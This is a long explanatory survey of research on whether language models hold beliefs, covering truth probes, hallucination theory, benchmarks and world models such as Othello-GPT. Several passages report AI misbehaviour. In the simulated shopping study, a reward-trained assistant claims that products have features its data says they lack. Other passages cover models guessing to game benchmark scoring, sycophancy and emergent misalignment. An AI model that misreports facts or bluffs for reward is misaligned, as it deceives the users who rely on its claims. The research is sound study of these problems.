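Instructions to play a character changed what the models wrote but barely moved the probe's scores. Training had effects of very different sizes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training from a written description of voice and worldview | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
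| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

With sample answers, the model behaved somewhat like the barrister, speaking in character but usually backing down when challenged. Character training produced a model that mostly stood by the character's claims and drew further conclusions from them, which is much of what belief* requires. Its inner scores changed only slightly, so a dispositionalist would find this stronger evidence of belief than a representationalist would.

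The probe score in the last row comes from claims about historical atrocities and the people behind them, not from outdated science, so the comparison is not like for like. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe may detect how likely a statement is to appear in text, or how well it fits its context, rather than whether the model treats it as true.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Lampinen and colleagues found that the direction separating true claims from false ones in a model's representations can depend on the persona. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the Darwin persona is a shallow role the assistant takes on, while a few personas go deeper and affect what the model represents as true.

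If they are right, the assistant is the persona most likely to have beliefs and the hardest one to test in this way. When the model plays Darwin, its claims about the aether conflict with what it otherwise represents as true, and researchers can detect that conflict. When the assistant says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, there is presumably no such conflict to detect.

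## Whether learning to predict text rewards truth

The pretraining loss depends only on what people write, so it favours tracking the facts only where they affect what people write. A chatbot that names Canberra as the capital of Australia is right, but pretraining would have taught it the same answer if Canberra were not the capital and enough people had written that it was.

### What the loss rewards

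For each token, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" in 90% of texts and with "Sydney" in 10%, and that nothing else in a text shows which it will be. If a model gives "Canberra" the probability q and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q).

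The average loss is lowest at q = 0.9, where it is 0.325 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that gave "Canberra" 99% would have a higher average loss, 0.470 nats, because its loss on each "Sydney" would be 4.6 nats. The best guess depends only on the shares of texts, so it would still be 0.9 for "Canberra" and 0.1 for "Sydney" if Sydney were the capital.

Real texts contain more clues. Suppose half of them come from careful writers, who always write "Canberra", and half from careless writers, who write "Sydney" a fifth of the time. A model that can tell the groups apart, perhaps by their spelling, can give "Canberra" a probability of 1 after a careful writer and 0.8 after a careless one. Its average loss then falls to 0.250. If it could predict every mistake with certainty, its loss would be zero.

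Predicting what writers will say about a single fact takes only statistics about those writers, but across many facts it helps to represent what is true. With 200 countries and 50 kinds of writer, a model could learn what each kind of writer says about each capital, which is 10,000 separate patterns. Or it could learn the 200 capitals and roughly how reliable each kind of writer is, which is 250 things. Facts also affect texts that never state them. A man who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital may still write that the coach on his school trip to parliament arrived in Canberra. A model that represents where parliament is will better predict the coach's destination. Representing the world could therefore be a means of predicting text, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest.

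Pretraining never targets truth directly, but knowing the truth can help a model predict text. How much it helps varies by subject. People who witness the same event independently tend to agree about what happened and to make different mistakes, so the facts are the best guide to what they will write. When people copy a mistake from one another, such as a quotation misattributed to Einstein, their texts agree just as much, and a model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake.

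Even a base model that represented every capital correctly would sometimes write the wrong one. If the best prediction after a careless writer's opening lines gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.2 as Australia's capital, random sampling from the model's predictions will pick it a fifth of the time. A base model's output is therefore poor evidence of whether the model represents the truth.

### Is everything a chatbot writes bullshit?

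In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't. A student who writes a confident essay about a book he hasn't read is bullshitting, even if some of his guesses are right.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that everything ChatGPT writes is at least soft bullshit, which they define as text produced with indifference to truth. Their reason is that developers design ChatGPT to produce text that looks like a person's, and it chooses words because they are likely. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, and they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions.

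They also object to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations". The word suggests that the system tries to perceive the world and sometimes fails, so people expect better sources to fix the problem. They argue that a chatbot with a database would use it only to make its text more convincing. Their examples are from 2023 and include a lawyer's brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented, and an early version of ChatGPT that often sent the wrong question to a mathematics program. A coding agent today has to read an error message and fix the fault that caused it, and it would hardly work if it used the message only to make its text more convincing.

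The argument also has to show that the trained model is indifferent to truth, which doesn't follow from its training objective. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. A pocket calculator has no concern for truth, yet few people would call its output bullshit when it shows that 12 × 12 is 144. Hicks and colleagues could answer that engineers designed the calculator to get arithmetic right. But then whether output is bullshit depends on the designers' aim, and the companies that post-train chatbots aim partly at accuracy. Researchers can measure how far they succeed.

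### The comparison with evolution

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already replied to similar arguments from Shanahan and from Bender, Gebru and colleagues. They compare training with evolution, which did not select directly for true beliefs either. But animals that are wrong about where food and predators are tend to die young, so selection produced brains that keep track of both. They conclude that a system will often track the truth to achieve something else, and that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They also tested two ways of reading beliefs from a model's activations, and neither generalised well.

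Selection can also favour errors. Suppose a rabbit loses 1 unit of energy by running away and 100 by staying put when a fox is near. The rabbit does best to run whenever the chance of a fox is above 1%, so most of its alarms may be false. The corresponding pressure on a language model is to imitate, because training penalises it as much for failing to predict a common mistake as for failing to predict a common truth.

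Evolution and pretraining also correct errors differently. A goat that misjudges a ledge falls, whatever other goats think. Pretraining penalizes a model only for mispredicting text, so the world can correct the model only through what people wrote. This hardly matters for the capital of Australia, since maps and plane tickets have corrected most of the people who write about it. It matters more on subjects where writers can be wrong for centuries without finding out. People are in a similar position, since evolution gives them good reason to trust their beliefs about ledges but much less reason to trust those about the origin of the universe.

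### Why models make things up

In May 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining would lead to errors like this even if every text in the training data were true.

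Their proof connects writing a statement with judging one. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If E is the set of plausible errors and |E| is their number, the model counts as accepting a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise. With V as the set of valid statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

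rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is a measure of poor calibration. A well-calibrated model that can't tell valid statements from errors must therefore also write errors.

For a person's birthday, for example, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model that knows nothing about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the model's error rate in judging is 1/2. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, for naming a date. A model that names a date at random is also wrong about 99.7% of the time.

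The model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text badly, because people do write birthdays down. This would show up in δ, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up. Kalai and colleagues show that if the two differ, the training program can lower the loss by scaling the model's probabilities up or down, much as a forecaster who keeps predicting a 70% chance of rain, but sees rain on 60% of those days, can improve by lowering her forecasts. Pretraining therefore tends to make δ small.

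If a model's probabilities were credences, a well-calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday would be right to give each date a probability of 1/365. The falsehood appears only when software picks one of those dates at random and prints it as the answer. An invented birthday is therefore better evidence that the model has no belief about the date than that it has a false one.

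A model is more likely to lack a fact that appears rarely in its training data, such as a private person's birthday, which may appear only once, in an obituary. Suppose the data contain ten mentions of birthdays, five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of two strangers'. Two of the ten mentions are of facts that appear only once, so the "singleton rate" is 0.2. Alan Turing used the same fraction to estimate the probability that the next item in a sample will be new. In this example, about a fifth of future mentions will probably concern people who haven't come up before, and a model can only guess their birthdays.

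For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. With a billion examples, 364 wrong dates and a singleton rate of 20%, a calibrated model will be wrong at least 19% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9 and the formula guarantees nothing.

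The result covers only facts that nothing else helps to predict. It doesn't cover the capital of Australia, for example, because the locations of embassies help to predict it. It also doesn't show that errors are inevitable in a finished chatbot, which could answer from a database and otherwise say that it doesn't know. Some errors have nothing to do with missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

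An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, contained no notion of truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), it counted everything in the training documents as fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated if and only if it produced a statement that wasn't in Wikipedia. A model that corrected one of Wikipedia's mistakes would have counted as hallucinating. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but its theorems assume that the training data contain no errors. Real training data contain errors, and models copy some of them, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

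### How post-training can push either way

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". Students bluff in exams for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues say people learn to express uncertainty outside school, where making up an answer is embarrassing, but they didn't test any people.

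They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it should decline. At 95% it would gain half a point. Several real exams have used penalties for wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

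People's ratings can also help or harm. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which post-training on human feedback made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found the opposite effect when training rewarded how satisfied customers were straight after a conversation. (Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user whatever is true, is a related problem.)

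Their experiment used simulated shopping. A customer wants a product with some feature, such as 8K resolution, but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of the products' features. In each scenario Liang's team took the cheapest of three products and made the table show that it had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. Another language model then judged whether the assistant had claimed that the feature was there. The results for Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, were:

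| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused or had only stopped reporting what it knew, Liang and colleagues also put the matter to it as a multiple-choice question and took the probability of its answer as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index",

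BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. Suppose a seller's credences that four products have a feature are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If he claims the feature for the first two only, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If he claims it for the last two only, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar also follows the truth, in reverse. If he claims it for the first and last only, r is zero and the index is 1. This matches Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting.

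Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the truth, more than it had lost track of it. The result partly supports Hicks, Humphries and Slater, since it shows a chatbot becoming more indifferent to truth, but it counts against their claim that all of a chatbot's output is equally indifferent. Before this training, the model's claims matched its information fairly well, so the indifference came largely from what the training rewarded.

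The measure of belief is open to question because training also shaped the answers to multiple-choice questions. The reward was also unusually bad, since the simulated customers gave their ratings before they could find out whether the product did what they wanted. A reward based on how many products were returned would have favored different claims.

### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test of 3,000 factual questions, which models have to answer without searching the web or using other tools. It publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

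wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the October 2026 rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the November rate at 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

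Of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 59% and partial answers or none to the rest, so the 59% is not its error rate on the whole test. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all the questions correctly, so its rate of 11% applies to the other 42%, and it was wrong on about 5% of the whole test. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of the models tested, 79%, but its rate is about 57%, because its net score of 67, which is roughly right answers minus wrong ones, implies that it was wrong on about 12% of all the questions. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero.

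All of these models learned to predict text, so text prediction alone can't explain why some guess so much more than others. Even changing how much a model reasons before it answers can change the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. Google's models have also changed quickly. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on an earlier version of the test. The questions have changed since then, but that could hardly account for a drop from 88% to 4%.

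The incentives have changed a little too. Artificial Analysis (2026) now weights accuracy on this test at 10% and not hallucinating at 5% in its overall index of model ability. Under the usual scoring, a guess with any chance of being right helps, but for a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, an extra guess raises the combined score only if it has more than about a 58% chance of being right.

The rate can't show whether a model that answered wrongly was guessing or had a false belief. Repeating each question would help, since a model that had learned a popular mistake would presumably give the same wrong answer every time. However, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists only one run per question.

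## Whether models carry inner states that track truth

A chatbot that gets a question wrong may be guessing, have a false belief, or represent the right answer internally but write something else. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by training probes to separate true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. Keller and Eisenmann compare this to a method in neuroscience that uses a classifier to decode what information the brain is representing from a brain scan. Scans measure brain activity only roughly, whereas researchers can record every number in a language model exactly.

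### The first truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth probe in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, about half of them true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They ran each statement through OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, and trained a small neural network to score the activations from 0 (false) to 1 (true). To check that the probe hadn't just learned patterns specific to one subject, they always trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a larger model, their probes were right 69 to 97% of the time, depending on the subject and the layer.

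Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler probe in *The Geometry of Truth*. It takes the average activations for true statements, μ_T, and for false ones, μ_F, and subtracts:

w = μ_T − μ_F.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose true statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 2), so w is (2, −1). The probe scores a statement by multiplying each activation by the matching number in w and adding the results. The point halfway between the averages, (2, 1.5), scores 2.5, which is the cutoff. A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe classifies it as true. One with (1, 1.5) scores 0.5 and is classified as false.

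Both methods need statements that people have already labelled. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe to give the two sentences scores p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is low when the scores add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the sentences is true. The second keeps the probe from giving every sentence a score of 0.5 by favoring scores near 0 and 1. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of only 0.0001. The probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. But they were only 62% accurate on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

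### The negation test

Few of Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained a "not". Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of them, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tried the probes on the new sentences. About half of these were true, so tossing a coin would have scored about 50%. The results for scientific facts were:

| Layer of LLaMA 30b (out of 60) | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on the originals and on other negations |
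|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

They ran the same test on statements about companies, and the probes scored 43 to 56% on the negations before the extra training. Five of the six scores before the extra training were therefore worse than chance. A probe that ignored "not" would get a negation wrong whenever it had got the original right, so it would score only 17 to 19% on the negated facts. The word evidently affected the probes' outputs, but not enough for them to classify negations reliably.

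Probes trained by Burns's method failed differently, scoring 50 to 57% and, at two of the three layers, learning to detect negation instead of truth. At the last layer, their scores averaged 0.968 for sentences without "not" and 0.035 for sentences with it. The loss did not penalize this, because the two scores added up to about 1 and neither was close to 0.5.

These results may partly reflect Levinstein and Herrmann's choice of layers. They probed only late layers, assuming that a model would judge a sentence's truth after working out its grammar and meaning. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that reached 94% on plain truths and lies using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. They report that in later layers the information either disappears or takes a form that a simple probe can't separate.

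Later work also suggests why the scores fell below chance. As Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Bürger and colleagues found two directions where earlier researchers had looked for one. True and false statements lie on opposite sides along a general direction, g. They also lie on opposite sides along a second direction, s, but there the sides swap when the sentence is negated. If t is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, the part of the activations that depends on truth is roughly t(g + s) for affirmative sentences and t(g − s) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences finds the direction g + s, and its reading of a negated sentence is

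t(g − s)·(g + s) = t(|g|² − |s|²).

This has the wrong sign whenever s is longer than g. Training on equal numbers of both kinds cancels s and leaves g, which works for both kinds if s and g are roughly perpendicular.

The extra training in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment added only 550 negated statements about companies to some 16,000 other statements. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes probes that instead learned from every statement together with its negation. On the middle layer of Llama-3 8B, a probe trained on statements about Spanish translations reached an average accuracy of 93.5%. The earlier failure on negations therefore seems to have come from how researchers trained the probes, and it is only weak evidence that models have no inner state that tracks truth.

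### What else a probe could be reading

Adding negations removes one shortcut, but Levinstein and Herrmann expect others to remain. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to recognise grass and sand, and then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. Truth probes have a worse version of this problem, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. Nearly all of those statements are also widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to scientists, so a probe that detected any of these properties would score almost as well as one that detected truth. One of Azaria and Mitchell's "true" statements, that humans have five senses, is widely believed but may not be true.

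Burns's method doesn't need labels, so it can use disputed statements too. But logical consistency doesn't single out truth either, since a probe that gave 1 to whatever most people believe and 0 to its negation would have a loss of zero.

A probe that seems to track truth might instead track popular opinion, which is an especially worrying possibility because pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write. The most useful test cases are questions that people often get wrong but the model answers correctly. If a probe marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false in a model that has learned how often people write it, the probe is probably not just tracking popularity.

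Even a perfectly accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information from a model's activations that the model itself never uses as a belief.

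### Four standards for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) responds to these problems by setting out what an inner state would have to do to count as belief-like. It first explains why researchers should look inside a model at all. Economists can get people to reveal their credences by paying them for accurate forecasts. Under one such scheme, someone who announces a credence of x gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. A person who is 70% confident of rain can expect 79 cents if they say so, but only 70 cents if they claim to be certain. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it, but researchers can inspect and alter its activations in ways they can't with a person's brain.

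Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards. These examples, several of them theirs, show what would count as passing and failing:

| Standard | What it requires | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually right about things the model should know | It marks "Paris is in France" as true, and does as well on other plain facts | It does no better than a coin toss on plain facts |
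| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together and don't depend on wording | It gives the same verdict on "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" | It marks both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as true |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works on every subject | A direction found with sentences about cities also works for plants | A direction works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
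| Use | The model relies on it when producing text | Researchers shift "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model advises taking a newspaper out in the rain | The shift changes the probe's score but not the advice |

They include accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model does so well. They also draw a comparison with interpreting a stranger's language, which has to start by assuming the stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, though not necessarily about monetary policy. The accuracy standard is hard to apply to a model trained on deliberately false texts, because its beliefs might be reasonable but mostly wrong.

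Uniformity is the requirement most open to challenge. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include it partly because a uniform state is more useful to researchers. A model might track the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another. They accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like state, a difference that wouldn't matter to a dispositionalist.

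Use is the hardest standard to test. True beliefs help both an honest adviser and a swindler, but the two say different things, so nobody can predict what a belief will lead to without knowing the goal. Use is also the standard that a good probe is most likely to fail without anyone noticing. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which components of a network fed a probe and which fed the model's output. Switching off the components that fed only the probe made its score collapse but almost never changed what the model wrote. Switching off those that fed only the output changed the text every time and barely affected the probe. Switching off those that fed both changed the text in 17 to 78% of cases.

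A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has a state that meets all four. They think that talking about models' beliefs will be much less helpful if none does.

### How models did in 2026

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. They trained simple probes on whole layers and also on single attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. The results were:

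- **Accuracy:** large models separated true statements from false ones strongly.
- **Use:** pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models went on to do.
- **Uniformity:** probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed the same across subjects.
- **Coherence:** this was only moderate across the models.

The results were particularly encouraging for single heads, hence the title. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. (Functionalists hold that what makes a state a belief is the job it does.)

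The result for use answers the uncle example, because what the probes detected affected the models' behaviour. The result for uniformity is more qualified, because it depended on varied training data, and Marks and Tegmark had earlier found that the truth direction could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence partly with calibrated probes, whose scores can be read as probabilities and should therefore obey the rules of probability. If a probe gives "Riga is in Latvia" 0.9 and "Riga is not in Latvia" 0.3, the scores are incoherent because they add up to 1.2 rather than 1.

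A model with perfectly settled beliefs could still produce such scores. Because of the two directions that Bürger and colleagues found, a probe would score a sentence and its negation differently unless its training had cancelled out the second direction. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complex sentences worked better in later layers, perhaps because a model has to judge A and B separately before it can judge "A and B". A probe at a fixed layer might therefore also measure a simple judgement after it is finished and a compound one while it is still in progress. Some of the incoherence could be in the model's beliefs themselves, as it often is with people. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect coherence for that reason, but we can't tell whether "moderate" coherence is better or worse than human coherence without giving people a matching test.

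### True, false or neither

Incoherence may also arise because most probes can only output "true" or "false". Someone who has never heard of a town called Staakess suspends judgement about whether it is in Marbate, believing neither that it is nor that it isn't. Either output would attribute to her a belief she doesn't have.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore built a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it beyond some threshold, as false if the knowledge supports its negation beyond a threshold, and as neither if the support falls short in both cases. With both thresholds at 0.8, a statement with a probability of 0.9 is true, one with 0.1 is false and one with 0.6 is neither.

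They wrote about 22,700 statements on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For statements that were neither true nor false, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that no model could have learned anything about them. They trained three probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and combined the three scores into probabilities. Most earlier probes had read only the last token, but theirs looked for the signal throughout the sentence. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for example, there is nothing to judge true or false until the word "Latvia". They also used a statistical method that returns a set of possible verdicts and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. If the set contains both "true" and "neither", the verdict is uncertain.

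In 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the three-way probe beat the two-way ones and carried over better to new subjects. The two-way probes often confidently marked statements about invented places as true or false, even after Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad adapted them to return "neither" when unsure. Asking the models directly didn't work well either, because they tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for instance, answered "false" too often.

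They also tested whether a model uses what the probes detect, by pushing its activations in the "true" direction just before the word that completes a statement. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random word, relative to the background variation. The effect was 0.44 for their probe, 0.41 for Bürger's, and 0.16 for the probe that subtracts averages, but Bürger's probe didn't carry over well to other subjects.

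Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" aren't opposites. This isn't very surprising, because the directions would be 120 degrees apart instead of 180 if true, false and neither formed three clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The existence of the third cluster is more important. If models represented ignorance as a point halfway between true and false, the invented cities should have landed there, and a two-way probe could have recognised them.

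It is less clear that the third cluster represents suspended judgement, because the probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar names such as "Staakess". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that the sentence "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way" would help, because it contains only familiar words but nobody knows whether it is true. However, the threshold definition would put a definite credence of 50% that the number is even in the same class as having no credence at all about Staakess.

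A probe that reliably gave a third verdict, "neither", would help explain chatbots' mistakes. If a model invents a stranger's birthday and the probe reads "neither", the model was probably guessing. If the probe reads "true", the model may have a false belief, and if it reads "false", the model has written something it represents as untrue.

### Inner evidence and behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that research of this kind has the wrong starting point. They argue that a probe can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Suppose a couple accept, for the purpose of their budget, that a new kitchen will cost £20,000, although they believe it will cost less. What they accept guides their actions and has to fit with their other plans, so it could meet much the same standards as a belief. But if a relative offers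 to cover any overspend, the couple may stop budgeting for £20,000, even though they have learned nothing new about the price. A belief about the price would change only in response to evidence about it.

To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. Friedman and Duede want researchers to do this with language models first, by changing the prompts, the tools a model can use, the earlier conversation and the model's training. They support this with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects by generating an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals resemble those of other fish, and that prey produces much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have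 missed.

The example is a good argument for observing behaviour, but it also supports looking inside the model, since the researchers then found the mechanism. Friedman and Duede agree that inner evidence can be useful and deny only that it provides most of the answer. Their point about acceptance also suggests a better use for probes, which is to test whether a model's "true" score for a claim changes when only the stakes change. A change would suggest acceptance. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are precise enough for this, and say that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself.

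Simon Goldstein and Levinstein draw nearly the opposite lesson, because models provide much less behaviour to study than people do but can be inspected completely. A model can also imitate someone else's behaviour. When Sturgeon and colleagues told a model to speak as Darwin, its answers changed but its probe scores barely moved. Asking a model what it really thinks doesn't avoid the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that its answer need not come from examining its inner state and may be influenced by anything in the question.

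However, researchers can make behavioural tests harder to pass by copying. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For example, a model with a credence of 0.7 in rain should recommend paying 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, but not 80 pence. The model doesn't need to want money, only to follow the payoffs in its instructions, and Smolin and Wilder also study how far models do that. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that inferred degrees of belief generally predict the responses of more capable models better.

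Consistent betting advice and coherent travel plans are harder to copy than a single correct answer. But a capable model playing Darwin might still give consistent betting advice, pricing every bet as if it were 95% sure that light travels through an aether. Its behaviour would fit a belief in the aether, so researchers would have to examine its activations to find out whether it represented the claim as false throughout.

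## Whether models build models of the world and plan with them

A truth probe checks one statement at a time, but understanding a situation means knowing how facts fit together. Someone who has kept track of the key and the cabinets, for example, can plan how to fetch both. Researchers say a system that keeps track of a situation in this way has a world model. Under Millière and Buckner's minimal definition, an inner representation is a world model if it preserves the structure of what it represents and the system's success depends on it. Some researchers also require the representation to be coherent as a whole, and others require that the system can use it to try out actions before taking them.

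### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence comes from a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a disc may change colour many times during a game.

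Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, gave the network, which they called Othello-GPT, only the names of the squares where players had moved, such as "C4" and "D3". They didn't tell it the rules, or even that C4 is next to B4. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any of the games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves, was wrong only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

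They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with one extra layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. The same probes were wrong on about 26% when applied to an untrained network, so their accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

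*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later explained why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. It stores something like 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply this value by 1 when Black is about to move and by −1 when White is, but a linear probe can only compute weighted sums. Linear probes trained to find "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead could read almost every square.

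*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) repeats a comparison by Kenneth Li, who led the original experiment. Two friends play Othello and call out their moves, and a nearby crow begins to call out legal moves too. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out like the discs in their game. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. It is then hard to deny that the crow uses the seeds to keep track of the game.

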